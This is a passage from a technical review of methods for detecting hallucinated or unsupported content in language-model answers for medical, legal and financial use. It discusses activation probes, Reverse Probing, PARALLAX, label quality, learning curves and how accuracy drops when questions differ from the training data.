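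The first row is odd because, if all ten answers mean the same thing, the lowest-perplexity answer should be right exactly as often as the group it belongs to. Faulty grouping could explain the difference. The specialists found that GPT-4o grouped the answers correctly, with one distinct meaning per group, for only 30% of the questions. A group that mixes several meanings can't match the official answer, so the most common meaning may sometimes have been marked wrong only because of faulty grouping. If such mistakes were more frequent where GPT-4o found many meanings, they would have raised the AUROC without making the signal any better at finding wrong answers.

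Even at face value, the result wouldn't save specialists much work. The percentages imply that GPT-4o's repeated answers had the same meaning on 21 of the 105 questions. A clinic that released only those answers would still send 80% of the questions to a doctor, and 2 of the 21 released answers would be wrong.

### Probes that score each detail

A long answer may contain dozens of facts, so a single score for the whole answer isn't much use to a reviewer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to score every token as the model writes it. The probes target made-up entities, such as names, dates, quantities and citations.

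Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the training data instead of domain experts. It picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The team counted the last two categories as hallucinated. It discarded any entity that didn't appear word for word in the answer, because Claude sometimes invented entities too. For its two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the team trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models.

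The simplest version is a linear probe on a layer near the end of the model. Often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last digits of a year, so training gradually shifts from scoring every token to scoring only the most suspicious token in each entity. A second version also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added inside the model, which can slightly change what the model writes.

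Obeso and colleagues tested the probes on answers to HealthBench, a set of health conversations that they had kept out of training. For Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 and the LoRA version 0.91. Perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy scored between 0.60 and 0.65. Han, Band and colleagues also found that activations predict errors in long answers, in models of up to 405 billion parameters (*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*). But in their tests a probe performed about as well as methods that draw many samples, so the size of the advantage that Obeso and colleagues found may depend on how they adapted semantic entropy to long text.

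With a threshold that flags 10% of the supported entities, the LoRA probe caught 71% of the hallucinated ones. If 20 of the 100 entities in a set of answers were hallucinated, the probe would flag 22 entities, 14 of them hallucinated. A reviewer could use these flags to decide what to look up first, but 6 of the 78 unflagged entities (8%) would still be hallucinated. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. When they had the model stop answering general knowledge questions whenever the probe flagged a likely hallucination, a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers.

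The method also has trouble with sentences that combine real details wrongly. For example, a sentence that recommends ibuprofen during pregnancy may contain no made-up entity, since the drug and the condition are both real. Claude sometimes labelled a longer phrase in such cases, but the probes mainly target individual details.

Probes trained only on short trivia answers, which are easy to label from an answer key, scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. A probe on one model could usually check another model's answers with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. A hospital that uses a closed model could therefore run that model's answers through an open model and probe the open one, though this takes extra compute. The small loss also suggests that the probes mostly detect signs of error that any model can pick up from the text, and depend little on the internal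 uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

### Reverse Probing

Clinical summaries are easier to check than answers to general questions, because a reader can compare them with the patient's record. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) uses this to find unsupported statements in existing summaries. A language model reads the summary without generating any text, and a classifier uses the model's activations and output probabilities to flag the tokens that the record doesn't support.

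The record here is the Brief Hospital Course, a doctor's account of the patient's stay. The system runs the summary through a frozen model (one whose weights don't change) twice, first with the hospital course in the input and then without it. At every position, the system looks up the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

Suppose the summary mentions the drug metoprolol. If the record mentions it too, the probability of "metoprolol" might be 0.30 with the record and 0.02 without it. If the record doesn't mention it, the probability might be 0.02 both times. One of the features measures this difference directly:

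$$\text{PMI} = \log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}}$$

In the first case it is 2.7 and in the second it is 0.

Delta energy is a similar comparison that uses the logits, the model's raw scores $z_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary:

$$E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}, \qquad \Delta E = E_{\text{with}} - E_{\text{without}}$$

Delta energy measures how much the record changes the overall level of the model's logits. Xiao and colleagues describe it more loosely, as the record's effect on the model's whole output distribution. Adding 1 to every logit lowers the energy by 1 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a hospital couldn't calculate delta energy from the token probabilities that some providers release.

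The full system computes 454 features per token for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 886 for models with 70 billion. They include the comparisons with and without the record, the probabilities of neighbouring tokens, the size of the activations at each layer, the model's attention to the record, and whether the token is a medical term. Xiao and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on these features, and two that combine many decision trees (XGBoost and CatBoost) worked best.

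Delta energy was the most consistently useful feature, ranking among XGBoost's top 20 in 47 of 48 experiments. On average it accounted for only 2.65% of the classifier's total improvement, so the signal is spread over many features. The average probability of the surrounding tokens came second, probably because unsupported statements span several tokens. Logistic regression, which can't combine features the way XGBoost does, relied mainly on the activations and did worse.

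#### Accuracy and running time

The labels come from *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Two medical experts marked unsupported facts in 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 generated by language models. In one example, the hospital course describes double vision and a prescription for artificial tears, but the summary adds an unsupported instruction to continue taking metoprolol and simvastatin.

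The experts found 286 unsupported facts in the doctors' summaries and 114 in the generated ones. Many of the 286 could still be true, because a doctor may know about a patient's heart medication, for example, from another part of the file.

Unsupported tokens make up only 7.3% of the doctors' summaries and 2.05% of the generated ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore rely mainly on AUPRC. This measure averages precision (the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported) over all levels of recall (the share of unsupported tokens that are flagged). Random flagging scores about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the generated ones. The table compares Reverse Probing with the best of eight existing methods.

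| Model that reads the summary | Doctors' summaries: best existing method | Doctors' summaries: Reverse Probing | Generated summaries: best existing method | Generated summaries: Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The improvement was large on the doctors' summaries and much smaller on the generated ones, which a hospital would most want to check. With the largest model, the improvement almost disappeared. Models trained on medical text did no better than general ones.

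The comparison also favours Reverse Probing because it is the only method that was trained on the experts' labels. A fairer test would compare it with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only output-level signals, like Wang's in finance, or only the words of the summary and the record.

The results for generated summaries may be too high as well. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), which first described the data, reports that the 100 summaries cover only 20 patients. Xiao and colleagues put 80% of the summary-record pairs in the training set and 20% in the test set. Unless they also kept each patient's summaries in the same set, the classifier will have trained on the records of most of the test patients. The test set is also small, since 20 generated summaries contain only about 23 unsupported facts.

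Reverse Probing took 17 minutes to process 100 summaries on one Nvidia B200 chip, including 2 minutes to train and test the classifier. Methods that sample repeatedly, such as semantic entropy, took 7 to 8 hours, or roughly 25 times as long. Simpler methods that process each summary once took 5 to 10 minutes but were much less accurate. These times exclude labelling, for which each expert spent 30 hours on the doctors' summaries and 20 on the generated ones. Settling their disagreements took another 10 hours.

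### Expert disagreement as a ceiling

Experts' labelling mistakes lower a detector's measured score, just as mistakes in an exam's answer key do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and an expert judges each answer correctly 90% of the time. The expert will mark 90 of the wrong answers as wrong, along with 90 of the right ones. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 wrong answers, but only 90 of the 180 that the expert marked. Measured against the expert's labels, its AUROC would be

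$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{90}{180} - \frac{10}{820}\right) \approx 0.74$$

Two such experts would agree on 82% of the answers if their mistakes were independent, which seems high. With the same experts, a perfect detector could score 0.90 if half the answers were wrong, so the ceiling is lower when errors are rare.

| Study | Who judged correctness | Agreement | Best result for the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
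| Penny-Dimri and colleagues | Three specialists for 105 questions, GPT-4o for the rest | None reported between the specialists | AUROC 0.97 by the specialists' verdicts, 0.76 by GPT-4o's |
| Obeso and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 with web search | Claude matched a human checker on 84% of 50 entities | AUROC 0.91 on health answers |
| Xiao and colleagues | Two medical experts, who then settled their differences | The experts agreed on 54% of the marked facts in doctors' summaries and 59% in generated ones | AUPRC 0.60 and 0.31 |

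Without an agreement figure for the three specialists, nobody can tell whether 0.97 is above what their labels allow.

Data from Obeso and colleagues allow an estimate of the highest score a detector could reach against Claude's labels. They inserted 904 errors into text based on Wikipedia and ran Claude's labelling on it. Claude overlooked about a fifth of the errors but never marked one as supported. It also marked 15.8% of the true entities as hallucinated. These false alarms matter most because the probes are tested only on entities that Claude listed. If 20% of the listed entities were really false, a perfect detector would score only 0.81 against such labels. It would score 0.91 if about 40% were false.

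The probe may therefore have learned to predict some of Claude's false alarms. It could easily do so, because Claude labels details it can't verify as hallucinated, and activations may well reflect how obscure a detail is. The 15.8% could be different for medical answers, but Obeso and colleagues expect real answers to be harder to check than Wikipedia text. Doctors would have to label a sample of the health answers to show how much of the 0.91 comes from detecting actual hallucinations.

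The two experts who labeled the summaries for Reverse Probing often marked different facts. If the 286 facts in the doctors' summaries include everything that either expert marked, scoring one expert against the other would give an F1 (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.70. Reverse Probing's best F1 was 0.55. That score counts tokens instead of facts, so the comparison is rough, but the detector seems fairly close to a second expert on the doctors' summaries. On the generated summaries, the experts' F1 would be about 0.74, while five of the six models scored only about 0.3 with the full set of features and XGBoost.

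Experts can increase their agreement by discussing their differences. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors judged individual facts in generated conclusions, discussed their disagreements and then judged a second batch. Their agreement, corrected for chance, rose by between 0.11 and 0.17, and a third doctor settled the remaining cases. The paper also argues that some disagreement is legitimate because experts have different priorities. A detector can't remove that kind of disagreement, and one trained on a single doctor's labels will reproduce that doctor's priorities.

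Measuring agreement among experts requires several of them to read the same text, which multiplies the work. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), clinicians agreed with an automatic check on 19 of 20 facts, but each clinician reviewed a different patient, so the study couldn't show whether they agreed with one another. By contrast, HLTH (2026) reports that at least three clinicians reviewed each of over 13,000 statements for VeriFact, a system that checks generated text against health records. This required at least 39,000 judgements about 100 patients.

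### When a rewrite removes the doubt

Doctors often write down their own uncertainty. A patient with "possible pneumonia" may need another scan, while one with "pneumonia" may go straight to treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether language models keep such distinctions when they rewrite clinical notes. The 1,200 documents in the test contained 9,184 pairs of a medical finding and a phrase showing how certain the writer was. GPT-OSS-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient.

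With a basic prompt, the models mentioned only 33% to 55% of the findings. Leaving a finding out of a summary can be reasonable, but the models preserved the original level of certainty for only 34% to 46% of the findings they mentioned. They stated 38% to 45% of those as definite facts and rarely added doubt. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for patients, it included only about 11% of the original findings at their original level of certainty.

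Telling the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain helped. The best result rose to 63% for summaries but was only 48% for patient versions. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the models fail to preserve uncertainty. When Du and colleagues showed 500 of the pairs to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked how certain the writer was, it chose the correct one of five levels 78% of the time.

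These rates are approximate. A rule-based program extracted the pairs, and two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 of them. They judged 82% correct, with a kappa of 0.61 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). About 35% of the pairs are plain denials, such as "no pneumonia", so the rates don't measure exactly how often a model drops a word like "possible".

Du and colleagues did not test internal signals, but the signals described above would probably miss many of these changes. Once "possible" is gone, "pneumonia" still appears in the record. The record makes that word more probable, so Reverse Probing would tend to treat it as supported. A probe for made-up entities would have none to detect, since pneumonia is a real disease. Semantic entropy wouldn't help if the model dropped the doubt in every sample. A hospital could instead have a second model compare how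 certain each finding is in the note and in the rewrite, but if that model were right only 78% of the time, a clinician would still need to check the findings that affect treatment.

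## How many expert labels the detectors need

If doctors have to judge 5,000 answers to train a probe, the probe saves them no work overall until it has let them skip 5,000 others. A clinic that produces 100 answers a day and can safely release half of them without review would reach that point after 100 days. If it switched to another language model before then, it would have to train a new probe, because the new model's activations would be different. The clinic would also need labels to certify the system, as explained earlier.

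The table lists the labels behind the main supervised detectors for expert tasks.

| Study | Training labels | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, medical exams | 800 (a right and a wrong answer to each of 400 questions) | Exam answer key |
| Wang, company filings | About 4,900 answers per model | A program that compares answers with a key |
| Santra and colleagues, court cases | 3,049 Indian and 4,260 European cases | Court decisions |
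| Khanmohammadi and colleagues, mixed questions | 10,000 questions | Answer keys, with GPT-5-nano grading free text |
| Obeso and colleagues, long answers | About 25,000 answers | Claude Sonnet 4 with web search |
| Xiao and colleagues, clinical summaries | 80 summaries of each kind | Two medical experts |

Only Xiao and colleagues trained their detector on experts' judgements of the text itself. The two experts spent at least 110 hours judging 200 summaries, about half an hour per summary. The other studies don't show whether a hospital could afford to train a probe for questions without an answer key.

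### The PARALLAX comparison

A detector that needs no labels would avoid this expense. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods, some trained on labels and some not. It tested all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and the leading ones on eleven other open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

In four of the six datasets tested (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal set taken from *Large Legal Fictions*), the prompt contains prepared right and wrong answers. The other two contain answers a model wrote freely. In RAGTruth, the model answered from supplied passages, such as news articles, and human experts marked the errors. HaluBench covers several subjects, and an automatic judge labelled its answers.

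The paper's conclusions rest mainly on two supervised methods, SAPLMA and DRIFT. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's probe, implemented here as a logistic regression on the last token's activations at one layer. DRIFT, introduced by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, averages the activations over the answer at four layers between 60% and 85% of the model's depth. It then takes the difference between each pair of layers and trains a logistic regression on the resulting 49,164 numbers. A simpler version that skips the differences and joins the layers' activations end to end did just as well. Another supervised method, which compares the activations just before and just after the answer, scored highest on HaluBench, with an AUROC of 0.97. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that this method needs prepared answers in the prompt, which HaluBench lacks, so the score is hard to interpret.

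The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | Trained on labels | Medical (MedHallu) | Legal | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Yes | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance over ten samples | Yes | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | No | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
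| MIND | No | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between ten samples) | No | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text-only control | – | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that supervised probes detect errors in freely written answers, that label-free methods perform near chance, and that no method works on RAGTruth. The result for supervised probes on HaluBench is solid, since DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 over the twelve models.

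The other two conclusions are less secure. Several label-free methods scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on HaluBench, which is weak but, with 500 answers, clearly better than chance. On RAGTruth, the paper states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but its own results include 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for another method. Either the 0.78 is a mistake or activation variance did work on RAGTruth.

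If the probes do fail on RAGTruth, it may be because an answer based on a passage is often mostly right. When 10 of an answer's 200 tokens are unsupported, averaging over the answer dilutes their effect by a factor of 20. Reverse Probing avoids this problem by scoring each token of a clinical summary with and without the patient's record.

#### How a benchmark can inflate scores

Suppose a developer takes 250 correct medical answers from a textbook and asks ChatGPT to write a plausible wrong version of each. The wrong versions may be longer, or use "may" and "often" more. A classifier could identify them by counting words, without any medical knowledge. A probe could learn the same differences in style, and it would then fail on a hospital's real answers.

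Scores on such datasets can be almost perfect. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, a 2026 paper, reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 for every probe on HaluEval's questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text-only control, which measures how many words two answers share and does not use the model's activations, reached 0.98 on HaluEval.

However, the control has a somewhat unfair advantage because it compares an answer with the reference answer, which no detector would have in use. A high score for the control therefore doesn't prove that a probe relies on wording. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of this reliance. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when a model had written the answers freely, although part of this drop could be because a model's own mistakes are harder to spot than invented ones.

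Wording may still help on HaluBench, where the control scored 0.77. DRIFT beats the control there by 0.14, compared with 0.41 over chance. On TruthfulQA it beats the control by only 0.04, below the 0.05 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu require before they count a result as more than an artifact.

The comparison provides little evidence about medicine and law. Both datasets use prepared answers, and the paper reports two different AUROCs for DRIFT on the medical dataset, 0.55 in its main results and 0.89 in its checks of high scores.

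### Two methods that need no labels

Chain-of-Embedding uses the path that a model's activations take from the first layer to the last. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the activations over all the tokens of an answer at each layer, which gives one vector per layer, $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_L$. For each step between layers they measure the distance $M$ between the two vectors and the angle $A$ between them. They divide both by the distance and angle between the first and last vectors, then average over the steps:

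$$\text{CoE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_l,h_{l+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)} - \frac{A(h_l,h_{l+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

The first ratio is the total length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. If a model took two steps, of lengths 3 and 4, and ended 5 away from where it started, this ratio would be 1.4. If the vectors turned through 60 degrees in total but ended 50 degrees from their starting direction, the second ratio would be 1.2, and the score would be (1.4 − 1.2)/2 = 0.1. In Qwen2-7B, the paths for right answers tended to be less direct and to turn less than those for wrong answers, so right answers tended to score higher.

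A second version of the score combines distance and angle in a way that limits the effect of extreme values. Across seven models, its average AUROC was 0.75 in mathematics and about 0.64 in reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The best of ten other label-free methods averaged 0.66 in mathematics and 0.55 to 0.59 in the other areas.

The pattern isn't the same in every model. For Qwen1.5-7B in mathematics, the score in the formula had an AUROC of 0.38, so wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not test Chain-of-Embedding, but they tested HalluShift, which measures the change of angle between two layers. Its AUROC on HaluBench was 0.31, and reversing the score would give a respectable 0.69. But a clinic could only discover that the score needs reversing by checking it against labelled answers, so even a label-free method requires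 some labels.

#### IRIS

IRIS trains a classifier on labels that the model makes for itself. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, describe the following procedure:

1. The model reads a statement and reasons step by step about whether it is true.
2. It states the probability that the statement is true, for example 0.9. This becomes the training label.
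3. The system records the last layer's activations at the last token of the model's reasoning.
4. A small neural network learns to predict the label from these activations.

Some labels will be wrong, so training gradually mixes each label with the network's own prediction and penalises overconfident predictions where the label is doubtful. Checking a new statement requires one extra response, in which the model writes out its reasoning again.

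With Llama-3.1-8B, IRIS classified 90.4% of simple true and false statements correctly, compared with 87.5% when the model just reasoned and gave a verdict. SAPLMA, trained on ground-truth labels, reached 89.7%. When trained on just 32 unlabelled statements, IRIS reached 84.6% accuracy, and gains levelled off after 128.

The results were much weaker on ChatGPT's answers to biomedical questions. IRIS and SAPLMA both scored 59.64%, and MIND, another label-free method, scored 40.36%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if IRIS and SAPLMA gave every answer the more common label and MIND gave every answer the other one. In finance, IRIS scored 78.8% and SAPLMA 77.8%, but even MIND scored 75.7%, so these scores too may be largely due to an uneven mix of right and wrong answers.

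IRIS has a more basic weakness in expert domains. If a model is confidently wrong about a drug interaction, it will probably give the false statement a high probability, and the classifier will learn from that probability as its label.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison includes a method named IRIS*, which scored 0.67 on HaluBench. This method trains no classifier and only compares the model's probabilities for "No" and "Yes" when the model checks an answer, so the comparison doesn't refute Srey and colleagues. Both papers still suggest that label-free signals from open models are modest at best on difficult questions.

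Training on expert labels doesn't always produce a better detector, either. On medical exam questions, Mishra and colleagues found that P(True), which needs no training, did as well as their probe. The probe beat token entropy and self-consistency by 0.06 to 0.11. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that output confidence beat activation probes in every model it tested above 410 million parameters. A clinic would do well to test the signals that need no training on a few hundred labelled answers before paying for thousands more.

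### Training on trivia

Trivia questions come with answer keys, so a developer can label a model's answers to them at almost no cost. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe trained on such labels works on other subjects. They ran six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA questions and recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model answered. The probe is the difference between the average activations for questions the model got right and those for questions it got wrong.

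For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. It can learn which questions are hard but has no access to the tested model's activations. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models when both detectors are trained only on trivia.

| Test questions | Probe | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
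| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The probe generalized to other factual questions much better than the text classifier did. But the text classifier did better on trivia in five of the six models, so a hospital with plenty of its own labelled questions might not need activations.

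Neither detector was useful on word problems, which take several steps of reasoning. Questions about company filings do too, so a trivia probe probably won't find the errors a bank's model makes on them. It's unclear whether the detectors would work on medical questions. Recalling a drug's side effects resembles trivia, but diagnosing a patient from their history takes reasoning, and the study tested neither task.

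The probe seems to measure partly how familiar the model is with a subject. Mistral-7B's birth years for Einstein and Darwin were among its highest-scoring right answers. But its wrong birth year for A. A. Milne, 1892 instead of 1882, also had a high score. A doctor would want a warning about this kind of error, where the model gets a number wrong on a familiar subject.

### Labels from a stronger model

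Developers often have a stronger model label the training answers, as Obeso and colleagues do. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3 to judge answers to biomedical questions. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), a judge model compares answers to news questions with reference evidence and marks the unsupported words, so developers can update the detector on new questions without manual labelling.

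The quality of a language model's labels depends heavily on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from seven language models with a person's labels for 900 answers to general questions, 401 of which were wrong. One prompt told the models to reject anything the reference answer didn't support, while another told them to reject only contradictions and false claims.

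Suppose the reference answer is "metformin" and a model writes "metformin, which lowers the liver's production of glucose". The addition is true but absent from the reference, so it would count as an error only under the stricter prompt.

| Judge | Strict prompt: right answers rejected | Strict prompt: wrong answers accepted | Correctness prompt: right answers rejected | Correctness prompt: wrong answers accepted |
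|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 76% of the right answers. With the correctness prompt, the three stronger judges disagreed with the person on 12% to 14% of the answers. Two people who independently labelled 300 of the answers had a kappa of 0.81, which implies that they disagreed on roughly 10%. These judges therefore agreed with the person almost as often as a second person would, at least on general knowledge questions with short reference answers. The results don't show whether they would agree as often with a specialist on clinical questions.

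#### What wrong labels do to a probe

Random mistakes in the labels do surprisingly little harm to a probe based on a difference of averages. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the average activations of wrong and right answers. If a share $\alpha$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled right are really wrong, the measured difference is

$$\delta' = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\delta$$

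The difference keeps the same direction and only gets shorter. For GPT-5-mini with the correctness prompt, $\alpha$ is 0.15 and $\beta$ is 0.13, so the difference shrinks to 72% of its true length. A developer would need about 1.9 times as many labels to estimate its direction equally well, but machine-made labels are cheap.

The formula fails if the mistakes follow a pattern. The strict prompt mostly rejects right answers that contain extra detail. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra detail, the prompt rejected 23% of right answers, down from 53%. A probe trained on the strict labels would partly learn to flag detailed answers, and more labels wouldn't correct this.

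Experts can check for such patterns in a small sample. If a judge is wrong about 14% of the time, experts could estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points by labelling 300 answers, and they could read the disagreements to see what kinds of answer the judge gets wrong. *HalluCounter* (2025) ran a similar check on 500 answers labelled by three annotators, and found that GPT-4o mini and two open models matched the annotators' labels about equally well.

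### Learning curves

A learning curve gives a detector's accuracy for different numbers of training labels. The published curves for probes rise quickly:

- For the trivia probe, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found robust performance with 160 questions, and 2,560 did as well as all 48,540.
- On TruthfulQA, DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best scores with 250 labels.
- In a model that answers questions about images, the probe in *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.936 with 50 labelled tokens of each kind, within 0.033 of its score with full training.

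Probes learn from few labels because the language model's activations already contain the error signal. Lee and colleagues found that most of this signal lies along a single direction. A rough estimate of that direction requires only two averages, one of the activations for correct answers and one of those for incorrect answers.

Training a whole network to classify text takes far more labels. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on HaluEval. The detector's F1 score was 0.01 with 2,100 examples, 0.70 with 5,300 and 0.95 with 21,000. The paper describes about 5,000 labels as enough for a usable detector, but 0.70 is only slightly better than the 0.67 that flagging every answer would score if half the examples were hallucinations.

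None of these curves comes from medicine, law or finance. A fast rise can also be a bad sign. On HaluBench, DRIFT was already at its full score with 20 training examples, and a difference that a probe can learn from so few answers may well be one of style rather than correctness.

#### Rare errors

The curves also come from data with many errors, such as TruthfulQA, where half the answers are wrong. Errors are rarer in a system that a hospital would consider using, so experts have to read more answers to find enough of them. For a difference of averages, the sampling noise from $N$ labels is proportional to

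$$\frac{1}{Np} + \frac{1}{N(1-p)} = \frac{1}{Np(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of wrong answers. Compared with an even mix, the number of labels needed for the same precision grows by a factor of $1/(4p(1-p))$. The factor is 5.3 when 5% of answers are wrong and 25 when 1% are. The 250 labels that were enough on TruthfulQA would become about 1,300 or 6,300. At the earlier price of 50 dollars a review, they would cost 66,000 or 316,000 dollars.

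### Choosing which answers to label

Active learning tries to reduce the number of labels by choosing the most informative cases for the expert, commonly those where the model is least certain. In Wang's financial test, about 65% of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong when its eight samples disagreed, so an analyst would find 100 errors by reading about 155 such answers, compared with about 330 answers chosen at random.

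But none of those 100 would be confident errors, which are the main reason for training a probe. To find 100 confident errors, the analyst would have to read about 440 unanimous answers. Finding them in medicine would take longer. In the earlier experiment on US licensing questions, a doctor without an answer key would have had to read all 746 unanimous answers.

A clinic could divide its labels between the two groups, or have a stronger model check the unanimous answers first and send a doctor only those it marks as wrong. The second method would let the doctor find more errors per hour but miss any error that both models make. To find out how common those shared errors are, the doctor would also have to read a random sample of the unanimous answers.

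## What happens when questions differ from the data a detector was built on

Developers usually train a detector on questions that are easy to label, such as exam questions. Patients and clients word their questions differently, ask about other subjects, and sometimes ask questions that have no right answer among the options. If the detector misses more errors on these questions, a threshold that looked safe in testing will let through too many wrong answers, and nobody will notice unless the new answers are labeled too.

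Comparing a detector's scores on two datasets shows how much its performance drops but not why. The second dataset may have different topics, a different style and wrong answers by different writers, and any of these could cause the drop. Mishra and colleagues tried to change one thing at a time in medical question answering.

### Specialty, writing style and exam

The team took 500 questions from MedQA, the US-style licensing questions, and paired each with its right answer and one wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles. One question about heart failure became:

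- Textbook: "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?"
- Patient: "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?"
- Clinical note: "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"
- Colloquial: "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol"

The probes were trained on textbook-style versions of 400 questions. Each prompt contained a question and a proposed answer, and the probe used the model's activations at the last token to predict whether the answer was correct. On the other 100 questions, also in textbook style, the mean AUROC was 0.775, ranging from 0.73 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.80 for Llama-3-8B, with Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B in between.

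The team then tested the probes on the other three styles and on two other sets of exam questions, MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams) and MMLU-medical (the medical part of a general knowledge test). They also trained new probes on questions from seven specialties and tested them on eight others.

The last column of the table shows what each loss would mean for a clinic that wants to catch 80% of the wrong answers. Its values are calculated from the AUROC, assuming that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread.

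| Test questions | Mean AUROC | Loss | Right answers flagged in order to catch 80% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook style, as in training | 0.775 | – | 41% |
| New specialties | 0.753 | 0.03 (from 0.784) | 45% |
| Other writing styles | 0.680 | 0.10 | 57% |
| MMLU-medical | 0.653 | 0.12 | 61% |
| MedMCQA | 0.561 | 0.21 | 73% |

Flagging answers at random would flag 80% of the right ones, so on MedMCQA the probe saves doctors almost nothing.

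The loss across writing styles is probably underestimated. For each style, the team used the layer that worked best on that style's test questions, but for the two other exams they kept the layer that had worked best on textbook questions. When they applied the same rule to the writing styles, the loss rose from 0.10 to 0.16, which is more than the loss on MMLU-medical. A hospital that has only exam questions to develop its probe would have to choose the layer this way.

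Clinical notes were the hardest style for every model, with a mean AUROC of 0.63 even with the best layer. Training on a mixture of all four styles raised the AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.06 on average. The simpler probe, which uses only the difference between two averages, beat the trained probe on clinical notes in all four models, by 0.07 on average. The AUROC of P(True) fell by only 0.06 across styles.

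The probe lost little performance on new specialties, but it worked better in some than in others, with mean AUROC ranging from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology. A hospital that used a single threshold could therefore miss many rheumatology errors while catching most of those in nephrology.

### Why one exam was so much harder

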